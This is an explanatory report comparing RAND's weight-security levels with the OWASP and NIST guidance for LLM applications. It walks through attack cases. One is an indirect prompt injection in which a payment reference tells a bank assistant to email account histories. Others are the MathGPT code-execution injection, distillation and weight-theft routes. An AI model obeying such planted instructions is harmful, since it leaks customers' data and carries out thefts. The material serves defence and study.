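# Security frameworks for frontier model weights and for enterprise AI applications compared

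## What the two kinds of framework protect, and from whom

Security frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) are written guidance on protecting AI models, and the software that uses them, from attack. Two kinds have developed since 2023. Weight-security frameworks are written for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of their time, to help them stop thieves, including foreign states, from copying those models. The central document comes from RAND, a research organisation. Application-security frameworks are written for the far larger number of organisations that use a model in a product or an office, usually a model that somebody else trained. The best-known documents come from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and NIST, the US standards agency.

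### From the weights to a bank's assistant

A modern AI model consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, but they are still just files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's limits or monitoring.

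RAND (2024) concentrates on weights because all the expensive inputs to a model (computing power, data and research) go into producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a stolen copy costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that price, GPT-4's training cost would buy at least 15 trillion tokens of output, or about 12 trillion words. These prices are old, but the argument depends only on the gap between them. A thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

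Most customers of a commercial frontier model have no access to its weights. The developer keeps the model on servers, and customers send it text and receive text back through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is one or more models together with the other components that make them usable, such as a chat window. An application is a system built for a particular job.

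Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website. Rather than train its own model, the bank pays to use a frontier developer's model, which runs on a cloud provider's machines. When a customer asks why a card payment failed, the bank's software looks up the card's terms in a store of company documents and the customer's recent transactions in a database. It adds both to the question, along with the bank's standing instructions, and sends everything to the model through the API. The model uses this material to write its answer. The lookup step is called retrieval-augmented generation. It matters for security because the weights contain nothing about the customer's account, and retrieval gives the model access to that information.

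The bank may also give the assistant tools to freeze a card, open a dispute or send an email. An assistant that uses such tools with little or no human oversight of each step is what Bengio and colleagues call an AI agent.

### Two thieves

Security specialists usually classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means that nobody can alter the information, or the behaviour of the system, without permission. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The bank could suffer all three kinds of harm, through a leaked statement, a falsified answer about a fee, or an assistant that stops responding on payday. So could the developer, through stolen weights, a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the training data, or an outage that cuts off every customer.

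RAND's report advises developers on preventing the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, which is a matter of confidentiality. It acknowledges that integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate APIs also matter, but does not cover them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project still in progress, is broader. It is intended to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

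Two imaginary thieves make the difference concrete. The weight thief wants the developer's model. The record thief wants the bank's customer files.

To steal the weights, an attacker has to reach the developer's network, the cloud provider's machines, or someone who works for either. The possible routes RAND lists range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. The defence therefore falls to the developer and the cloud provider. The size of the weights helps them, because terabytes take time to move and leave traces in network traffic, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture. Few uses of a model require anyone to read the full weights, so the developer can also put them behind interfaces that resist copying. The bank can contribute almost nothing to this defence, because it has no copy of the weights to guard, and however well it secured its own assistant, the weights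 would be no safer from a break-in at the developer.

The exception is distillation, which lets a thief get much of a model's value without touching the files. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, until the student acquires similar abilities. RAND included it among the routes that its report covers. Distillation requires a great many answers, which the API supplies. If the bank lets its API credentials leak, the weight thief can collect answers on the bank's account. The bank's carelessness then becomes the developer's problem, although the developer is better placed to spot the pattern because it sees the traffic of all its customers.

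The record thief can ignore the weights. The obvious tool is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. It works because the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. An indirect injection, which is harder to notice, places them in material the model will retrieve. For example, the record thief sends a customer one cent, with a payment reference that reads as a command to email the account history to a certain address. When the customer asks about recent transactions weeks later, the bank's software retrieves the reference along with the other payment details, and an assistant with an email tool may obey.

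*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI, lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because the same technique can stall an assistant, corrupt its answers or leak its files. Under privacy it also lists the compromise of connected resources, which is the bank's problem.

The developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, and every business that uses the model benefits if this works. But the developer's help is limited because it does not know which of the bank's customers may see which records. The bank does know, so it can set up its database to release only the records of the person who has logged in, whatever query the model sends. It can also require a human to approve any message sent outside the bank. These measures are worth more than the training because they hold even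 when the model follows a planted instruction.

The two problems mostly fall to different organizations, but they are connected. Someone who stole the weights could pass the model to someone trying to steal the bank's records, who could then test prompt injections on it until one worked, without the developer seeing. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI, has a category for this kind of preparation and warns that some of it is hard to counter because the attacker can do it offline. The same cloud provider may also hold both the weights and the bank's records.

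Insiders threaten the developer and the bank equally. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes the threat as an insider's potential to use authorised access, or knowledge of an organisation, to harm it, including through complacence or by accident. The insider might be an engineer who sells access to the weights or a clerk who copies customer files to a home computer. Software might also count, since one definition in NIST's glossary entry *insider* covers an "entity" that uses its authorised access in a way its authorisers did not approve. The bank's agent fits that definition fairly well when it emails an account history because a payment reference contained an instruction to do so. Another definition in the same entry begins with "any person", so the terminology is not settled. Whether or not agents count as insiders, MITRE describes them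 as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

### Four forms of document

A security manager at the bank or the developer will find four forms of guidance: a graded scale, a ranked list, a taxonomy and a catalogue of controls. Each form suits different decisions, and some of the apparent disagreement between the traditions comes from their difference in form.

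A graded scale helps in judging how much security is enough. RAND, a nonprofit, nonpartisan American policy research organisation, built its scale after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The scale has five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, so a developer and a government can name a level and mean the same thing by it. RAND wanted that shared understanding because some developers had begun to publish safety policies that tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards, and outsiders had no good way to judge how much security those policies promised. Attackers differ in money, skill, staff and existing access, and the scale reduces these to one number, a simplification RAND acknowledged.

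OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation known for ranked lists of software risks, which are most useful for deciding where to start. It launched its Top 10 project for large language model applications in May 2023 with a small group of volunteers. The wider project that now maintains the list is an open community, with more than 30,000 members in September 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, which contributors to the 2026 edition also checked against thousands of recorded incidents. The two sometimes differ. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported relatively few recorded incidents. That may mean that practitioners overrate the risk, or that victims seldom notice or report it. The list also doesn't define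 a level of security to reach, so a bank that had dealt with all ten entries would not know from the list whether it could hold off a foreign intelligence service or only an unskilled attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues wrote a NIST taxonomy that gives people a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce, and most of its standards and technical guidance are voluntary for organisations outside the federal government. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because they think this depends too much on the setting. Their index lists model extraction, the reconstruction of a model through queries, under predictive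 AI, which classifies or forecasts, but not under generative AI. Readers who rely on the index could therefore overlook extraction as a threat to generative AI, the kind that the bank is renting and the weight thief wants.

MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres for the US government, maintains a related framework called ATLAS. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of how hackers behave, and draws its entries from real attacks and from demonstrations by security teams. ATLAS follows the attacker's progress, grouping techniques under 16 tactics, or aims, such as reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). Labels show whether a technique is only feasible, has been demonstrated, or has been used by attackers. ATLAS covers both thieves. According to MITRE, an attacker may reach a model through the system that houses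 it, such as the developer's servers, through a public API, or through a product that uses it, such as the bank's website.

Finally, a catalogue of controls is for the person who has to install them. A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve an action. NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, applies to information systems of every kind, which makes it unwieldy for any one kind, so an organisation or a community can write an overlay. According to NIST, the writers select controls from the catalogue, modify them for the risks of a particular technology, add guidance, and fill in the values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how many failed logins lock an account. NIST is now preparing voluntary overlays for AI. The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when it was renamed COSIS after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence"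 in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans separate overlays for organisations that use an assistant, like the bank, and for developers, and it lists model weights among the components to protect.

OWASP maps its 2026 list to NIST's guidance and to MITRE's ATLAS. RAND consulted ATLAS and an early draft of NIST's taxonomy, but chose its own structure because its subject was narrower. OWASP does not name RAND among the frameworks in its announcement of the mappings. It remains an open question whether the two traditions ignore each other or meet only through NIST and MITRE. If they do keep apart, this could be a sensible division of labour between people who face different thieves, or an oversight. It is also unclear who is responsible for an attack that begins with the bank's credentials and ends with a copy of the developer's model.

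## RAND's five security levels for model weights

A developer that promises SL3 security is promising to stop a particular class of attacker, which means little unless someone can judge which safeguards stop which attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) made that judgement for RAND in four steps. They sorted attacking operations into five classes, listed the ways to steal weights, estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and assigned safeguards to security levels. They relied heavily on expert opinion at every step.

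### Experts, attackers and routes

RAND interviewed eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two insider threat specialists. These add up to 32, which matches the method chapter, so the 31 given in the conclusion is probably a mistake. Many of the interviewees knew the systems first-hand, but 14 worked for companies that would have to pay for the security measures the levels required.

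The five operational capacity classes describe an operation by the people, time and money behind it and what the attackers have when they start.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
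| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for the insider, legitimate access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

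The same government can fall under both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. Whether a developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on how much some state wants its model, which the developer cannot control and may not know.

OC3 covers attackers as different as a crime syndicate and a disgruntled researcher, who has far less money and skill but much better access. RAND put them together because defending against either costs about the same. The safeguards only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets.

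RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, use stolen credentials, break the access-control system, or avoid it by finding a less protected copy. They can also eavesdrop or reach into a supposedly isolated network, enter the building, get in through a supplier, or bribe or extort staff. The remaining category, attacks specific to AI, has only five entries. The other 33 vectors would threaten almost any valuable secret on a computer, so protecting weights is mostly ordinary security against unusually strong attackers.

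RAND normally listed an attack only if it had a documented real-world success. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new attack likely, or when several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Most of the successes did not involve frontier models. For instance, hackers got into the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Such cases show that a route exists, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would lead to a frontier model.

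### From a score to a safeguard

The experts helped RAND score each attack for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, and accounts for whether the attackers would accept the cost and risk. Success means a real step towards stealing the weights, even if the attackers don't obtain them.

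RAND showed the experts tentative scores, asked them to correct any they thought mistaken, and then held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted, and describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The scores are too rough for the difference between a 3 and a 4 to mean much.

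A safeguard against an attack belongs in the lowest security level whose class of attacker scores above 1 on that attack. A score above 1 means the attack has more than a one in five chance of succeeding, which is when a developer needs the safeguard.

Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. An amateur with $1,000 is unlikely to succeed in bribing an engineer, but a crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance. Safeguards against bribery belong in SL3 because OC3 is the first level with a score above 1. Planting a job candidate scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. Crime syndicates score only 1, presumably because the attack requires a spy who can pass a technical interview and a sponsor who can wait for months or years. Leading states have a 40–60% chance in a standard operation, so safeguards against planted candidates belong in SL4.

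The benchmarks, RAND's lists of safeguards for each level, roughly follow this pattern. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, with background checks on all employees and a thorough screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. SL4 adds a programme as strict as the one the United States uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The background checks at SL3 may also expose a planted candidate, although the pattern doesn't require a defence against that attack until SL4. The lists differ from the pattern because one safeguard often works against several attacks, and because RAND adjusted them in several rounds of consultation instead of applying the pattern mechanically.

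Of the 38 attacks, ten first score above 1 at OC1, five at OC2, fourteen at OC3, eight at OC4, and only one, military takeover, at OC5, where it scores 2. The rule alone would therefore explain why SL3 is such a large step, but it would explain almost nothing about why SL5 should differ from SL4. OC4 and OC5 attackers differ in their odds of success. An OC5 operation has a better than 80% chance of planting a candidate, against 40–60% for OC4, but both exceed the rule's 20% threshold. The experts based the heavy additions at SL5 on their judgement of what stopping an OC5 attacker would require.

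An attack can still succeed at a score of 1. If ten operations each had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one gang will often stop the next, but RAND also notes that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds.

There are other reasons to think the scores are too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on cost also mislead, because a state that has already built its tools spends very little to reuse them. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would have a much harder time protecting its weights from its own government if that government were prepared to use its powers at home.

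The scores help in deciding what to defend against, but they only estimate how well attacks would work against a company with weak security, not one that had implemented everything on the SL3 list. RAND's method doesn't include testing a finished system, so the claim that SL3 would probably stop an OC3 operation is also an expert judgement.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of standard security practice: encryption, prompt software updates, hardware security keys, and a rule that weights stay on servers, not laptops. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 through SL5 require changes to how the company works.

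| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Crime syndicates and insiders | Most standard operations by leading states | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Access to weights | Software that resists copying | Special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |
| Data centre | Guarded or locked at all times | Human guards and digital systems on every route; no phones nearby | Several armed guards; nobody works alone |
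| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | SL4's team, plus a dedicated search for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

A layer counts as independent only if experts would expect it to hold after all the others had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the developer must treat the whole system as having failed. Higher security levels require more layers because of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. A gang may have one or two, but a state may have dozens and could use them to get through several layers in a row.

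The most disruptive change at SL3 is that even people authorized to use the weights can no longer read them directly. RAND suggests three ways to arrange this. The security team can approve a few narrow functions, such as text in and text out. It can let researchers run any code on a server that releases very little data. Or it can give them a room of disconnected machines that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND also suggests limiting the restricted server access to 100 people, access to the isolated room to 50, and permission to make copies to 20. Much existing software, including popular tools for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally), fits none of these arrangements because it needs full access to the weights.

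SL4 is based on the assumption that a state can defeat software. The important limits are therefore enforced in hardware, where an attacker who has taken over a computer cannot switch them off. A central measure is confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip decrypts the weights and runs the model, while the rest of the machine receives only the answers. In 2024 this was not ready for production on the processors that AI models use. A change to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that a thief who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve it overnight. The security team can veto product decisions, and the developer vets its investors. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet SL4.

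RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. SL5 requires protecting the weights as strictly as the most closely held US government secrets, and giving senior staff bodyguards and counterintelligence support. Under SL5, nobody can recover a lost key. Much of the necessary equipment did not exist when RAND (2024) was published, although RAND avoided measures that needed new science. RAND judged it infeasible at the time to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop. A separate project has since set out to write a standard for SL5.

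RAND also listed eight urgent steps, most of which a developer could take within about a year. They included keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored places, giving fewer people access, and hiring outside teams to attack the system. According to RAND, frontier developers had not yet fully carried out these steps.

### Twenty months for a terabyte

The higher levels limit how much data can leave, which slows theft because the weights are so large. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by all routes combined, including discs and paper. The only exception is for weights that leave inside sealed hardware. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 months to take a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model. By then the defenders would have had many chances to notice, and the model might no longer be worth much.

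The lower levels also limit how much data can leave, but the limits don't get steadily stricter from one level to the next. In one of RAND's SL3 examples, up to 50 accounts may each take out one gigabyte a month. The total matches SL5's allowance of 50 gigabytes a month, but the SL3 limit covers only one route, so an attacker who finds another can ignore it. At SL4, hardware limits the combined output of all network connections to a share of the weights' size, such as 5% a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so taking all the weights would need 20 years. SL5's allowance, 600 gigabytes a year, is looser on paper for a model of that size, but it covers data that people carry out by hand, and SL5 also applies SL4's limit to any remaining network connection. The 5% limit and SL5's allowance are equal for a 12-terabyte model, and SL5's allowance is stricter for anything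 larger.

How long such limits delay a thief depends on how much data the thief needs. RAND warned that a reduced-precision copy, or even a quarter of the weights, might be good enough to be dangerous, and advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Brown, Rivera and colleagues have since compressed a model's weights more than sixteenfold with little loss of performance (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026), which would shorten the 20 months considerably. RAND also accepted that the approach could become unworkable if much smaller models became dangerous.

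Isolation is also hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that classified government networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet, communicated with it by accident about 300 times a year.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details, with some wanting the level a little higher and others a little lower. They disagreed fundamentally about the levels above that. Some thought SL3 was already enough to stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money. The waste is greater if the second group is right, and in that case a government worried about theft should look for something other than better security.

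Limits on output, which the calculation above relies on, were among the most contested measures. Some experts considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use. Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, and others said such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND thought more restrictive interfaces could do much to ease this second dispute, because they let people use the weights without being able to copy them. It did not resolve the dispute over output limits, but kept the limits in its lists.

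Opinions differed on whether model extraction, or working out a model's weights from its answers, is very easy or obviously infeasible, with some in between. RAND chose scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, which make opinion look more settled than it was.

The experts generally saw insiders as a major source of risk. They overwhelmingly supported confidential computing and insisted on sound basic infrastructure, without which a security team cannot see what is happening on its own network. They agreed more easily on which measures to include than on which were most effective, so it is hard to say how much security a developer loses by skipping one.

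RAND describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Developers may reach the same goal by other means, and RAND expected its lists of safeguards to need correction. It cites several government standards as sources of safeguards but does not ask developers to be certified under them. There is no official RAND test that a developer must pass before rating itself SL3.

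RAND observed that general frameworks, including one of NIST's, had moved away from fixed levels and left each organisation to set its own requirements. This suits a company that would suffer most of the harm from its own mistakes. The bank in the earlier example comes close, since its customers would suffer too but the damage would be limited. The theft of a dangerous model could harm people who had no dealings with the developer, so RAND wanted a shared scale, even a rough one. The risk of fixed levels is that a security team works through the list and neglects a weakness specific to its own company.

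### What the levels leave out

RAND set aside integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate interfaces mainly because AI security as a whole was too large a subject. It focused on the part where it thought theft would do the most damage and defence was feasible, and called for further work on the rest. It also excluded models that anyone can download, since guarding one copy would not keep the weights secret.

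RAND's list of attacks leaves out two kinds that matter particularly for a comparison with application security: data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and most prompt injection. RAND says it left them out because they are less likely to be part of a theft of weights. That is reasonable for attacks like the record thief's attack on the bank's customer files.

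But RAND does include prompt injection that makes a system run an attacker's code. Its example is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn mathematical questions into short programs and then ran them. An attacker phrased a question so that the resulting program exposed the application's environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and keys. RAND scored this kind of attack 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, so even an amateur has a 20–40% chance against a weakly defended company. No other AI-specific attack scores above 1 for amateurs. A technique that belongs mainly to application security is therefore also one of the easier first steps towards stealing the weights.

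Other measures in the levels also go beyond keeping weights secret. SL3 includes monitoring and blocking attempts to get dangerous content out of a model, although RAND had set misuse aside. It also includes regularly comparing the developer's software with a trusted master copy, which protects integrity as well as secrecy. The levels contain a few measures against distillation too.

Availability is different because SL5, the highest level, deliberately reduces it. The developer may not break a security rule even to get a failed system running again. For example, an engineer could not connect a diagnostic device to the isolated network during an outage. This is sensible for protecting the weights, but it could be a serious failure for the bank, whose assistant would stop answering customers in the meantime. A bank that chose its supplier by security level alone might therefore get a less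 reliable service.

### From weights to ideas

In 2024, RAND also chose not to address how to keep a model's architecture and source code secret. The architecture is harder to guard than the weights because far more people need to know it. RAND returned to this problem in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They are valuable because they save computing power. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance. A thief who obtained the latest insights could skip years of research.

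Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker, listed 44 attack vectors in nine categories, and defined five corresponding insight security levels. These build on the levels for weights. A developer first needs suitable protection for its models, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and then adds measures to protect its insights. The two levels can differ, so a developer that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

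Limits on output do little to protect insights, because an insight may fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people or computers hold the whole of an important idea. The experts rated human routes to insights as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, whereas RAND had scored bribery, extortion and similar methods of obtaining weights at 1 for both OC1 and OC2. A researcher may give away something important in a conference talk or a casual conversation, and the listener needs no budget to learn it.

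The first two insight levels are close to normal good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and stronger controls on insiders. Levels 4 and 5 could require shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to interfere with daily work more than the equivalent protection for weights, because a developer can restrict access to a file but its researchers still have to talk to one another. They leave each organisation to decide which insights justify the restrictions.

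## OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications and its entry on model theft

OWASP listed model theft among the ten greatest risks for large language model (LLM) applications in 2023, the year before RAND published its five security levels. The next edition replaced that entry with one that covers copying a model by querying it but omits most of the ways to steal the model's files.

### One entry in three editions

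OWASP (2023) ranked insecure plugins tenth in an early draft, but model theft had taken that place by version 1.1 in October. The model theft entry, OWASP's *LLM10*, defined the risk as "unauthorized access and exfiltration of LLM models by malicious actors or APTs". An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient attacker, often one that works for a state.

Several of OWASP's examples resemble the attacks RAND describes. An attacker enters the company's model repository through a misconfigured network, a disgruntled employee leaks a model, or a failure at a supplier exposes it. In other examples, the attacker collects enough answers through the API to train an imitation without ever accessing the model's files. OWASP cautioned that querying a model could reproduce it only in part, since some of the answers would be nonsense.

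The nine recommended safeguards included strict access controls on the places where models are stored and trained, a central register of models in use, audits of the access logs, and limits on API requests. The list covered physical security in only four words, at the end of an item about training models to detect extraction. The harms OWASP listed were financial loss, a damaged reputation, a lost competitive advantage, unauthorised use, and exposure of any sensitive information inside the model. Nearly all of these fall on the model's owner, whereas RAND worried most about what a thief could do to everyone else.

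The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, removed Model Theft and an entry on denial of service, and moved much of their content into *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The new entry combines them because, according to its introduction, attacks that disrupt a service, run up its bills or "steal intellectual property by cloning a model's behavior" all depend on an application that lets people make too many requests.

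That is a good reason to group denial of service with copying a model through queries. Both attacks can involve very large numbers of requests, so their traffic looks similar and a limit on requests slows both. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an engineer who leaves with the weights, because that theft requires no queries. Accordingly, the examples no longer include the break-in or the disgruntled employee.

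The new entry keeps some of the safeguards against model theft. Access controls on stored models, the central register and an approval process for deployment come last among its 15 measures, though they have little to do with excessive requests. Monitoring for unusual use of resources replaced the audit of access logs, and it could easily miss someone copying a file. One of the seven examples still mentions weights, which an attacker harvests through a side channel, meaning indirect signs such as response times, but OWASP does not explain how this would work. A new measure against copying is to withhold the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, because they reveal more than the words alone.

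In the edition that dropped model theft as a category, OWASP lists RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* eighth among the entry's ten references. The 2023 entry instead cited MITRE's ATLAS and news reports about LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked online. So the two traditions do sometimes cite each other, but the newer entry only lists RAND's report and uses neither its security levels nor its classes of attacker.

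In 2026 Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, with a new emphasis on cost. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security-testing company Invicti, quotes OWASP's warning that "Attackers can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Even a single request can be expensive if the model reasons at length before answering. The definition still includes cloning a model, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs involved, so the higher rank isn't evidence of growing concern about theft.

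Compromised weights now come under Supply Chain. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covered the risk that someone might tamper with a third party's model or data before an application's builder used it. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry includes "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means relying on a file, such as model weights, without good grounds for trusting it. Weights compromised in this way are altered rather than stolen, and the harm is a loss of integrity that falls on whoever installs them.

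Dropping Model Theft makes sense for the list's readers. OWASP (2023) wrote mainly for people who design and build applications and plug-ins, and a bank that rents its model has no weights to protect. But if a bank downloads a free model and trains it further on customer records, the resulting weights may contain private information and need protection. The 2023 entry covered the theft of such a model. RAND excluded models that anyone can download, and since 2025 the Top 10 has covered such theft only indirectly, through the remaining access controls and the entry on sensitive information.

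### The longer guide

OWASP still treats stolen weights as a separate threat in its *AI Exchange*, a much longer guide at 384 pages. Practitioners and a group of selected experts maintain the guide, and OWASP credits it with shaping ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security.

The Exchange sorts threats by where they arise. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* has a section on the "direct runtime model leak", in which an attacker takes the parameters (weights) from a system in use. A competitor might want them for their commercial value, and an attacker might want a private copy to practise on. A 2025 copy of the full guide also has separate headings for the theft of parameters during development and for leaks of source code. OWASP covers copying a model through its answers under "model exfiltration" in *2. Input threats*.

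OWASP therefore dropped theft of weights from its short list but kept it in its wider guidance, where the treatment is brief. The 2025 copy of the Exchange has less than a page specifically on theft during development, after a ten-page introduction to development threats in general, and about two pages on theft from a running system. A developer could learn from the Exchange that the threat exists, but would need something like RAND's report to plan a defence against a state.

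The Top 10 also converts into a checklist more easily than a guide of nearly 400 pages does. A security team that works only from the list could reasonably conclude that OWASP regards model copying as a problem of too many requests.

### The ten risks of 2026

Eight of the ten entries changed places in 2026 and one changed its name, as Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) noted.

| 2026 | Entry | What can go wrong | 2025 |
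|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text, or an instruction hidden in an image, audio or video, makes the model act against the builder's intentions | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data to someone with no right to it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action | 6 |
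| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or piece of software from outside is flawed, or someone has tampered with it | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts what the model learns from, to plant a bias or a hidden behaviour | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Excessive use causes an outage or a huge bill, or lets someone clone the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A false but convincing output leads to a bad decision or action | 9 |
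| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts the instructions, tool descriptions or documents that the application gives the model out of the user's sight | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the numerical index that a retrieval system searches | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays what the model produces without checking it | 5 |

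OWASP limits the list to models that work as components of an application and covers agents in a separate Top 10, first published in December 2025.

Anyone who claims to follow the Top 10 needs to say which edition. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reports that OWASP's main page for the list still showed only the 2025 ranking on 12 August 2026, more than a week after the release.

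### Votes and incidents

For the 2023 list, contributors brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 possible threats. They cut these to ten over several rounds of voting, and small teams then refined each entry and put it out for public review. OWASP counted nearly 500 experts in the group, more than 125 of them active. The contributors it named came from many security vendors and from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the model developer Cohere. None listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. People with a frontier model's weights to protect were therefore a small minority, and some of the others worked for companies that sell defences for applications. RAND's panel was weighted more towards the companies that would have to pay for the defences.

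The ranking still depends mostly on votes. According to Invicti, votes from hundreds of practitioners counted for three-quarters of the weight in 2026, and incident data counted for the rest. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

The rankings from the vote and the incident data differed most on two entries. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and ended up seventh. Sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both.

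These positions show that OWASP cannot simply have averaged the two rankings. With the stated weights, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would average 3.5, while one that came second in both would average 2 and rank higher. Either OWASP combined scores in which prompt injection had a very large lead, or someone chose to keep it at the top.

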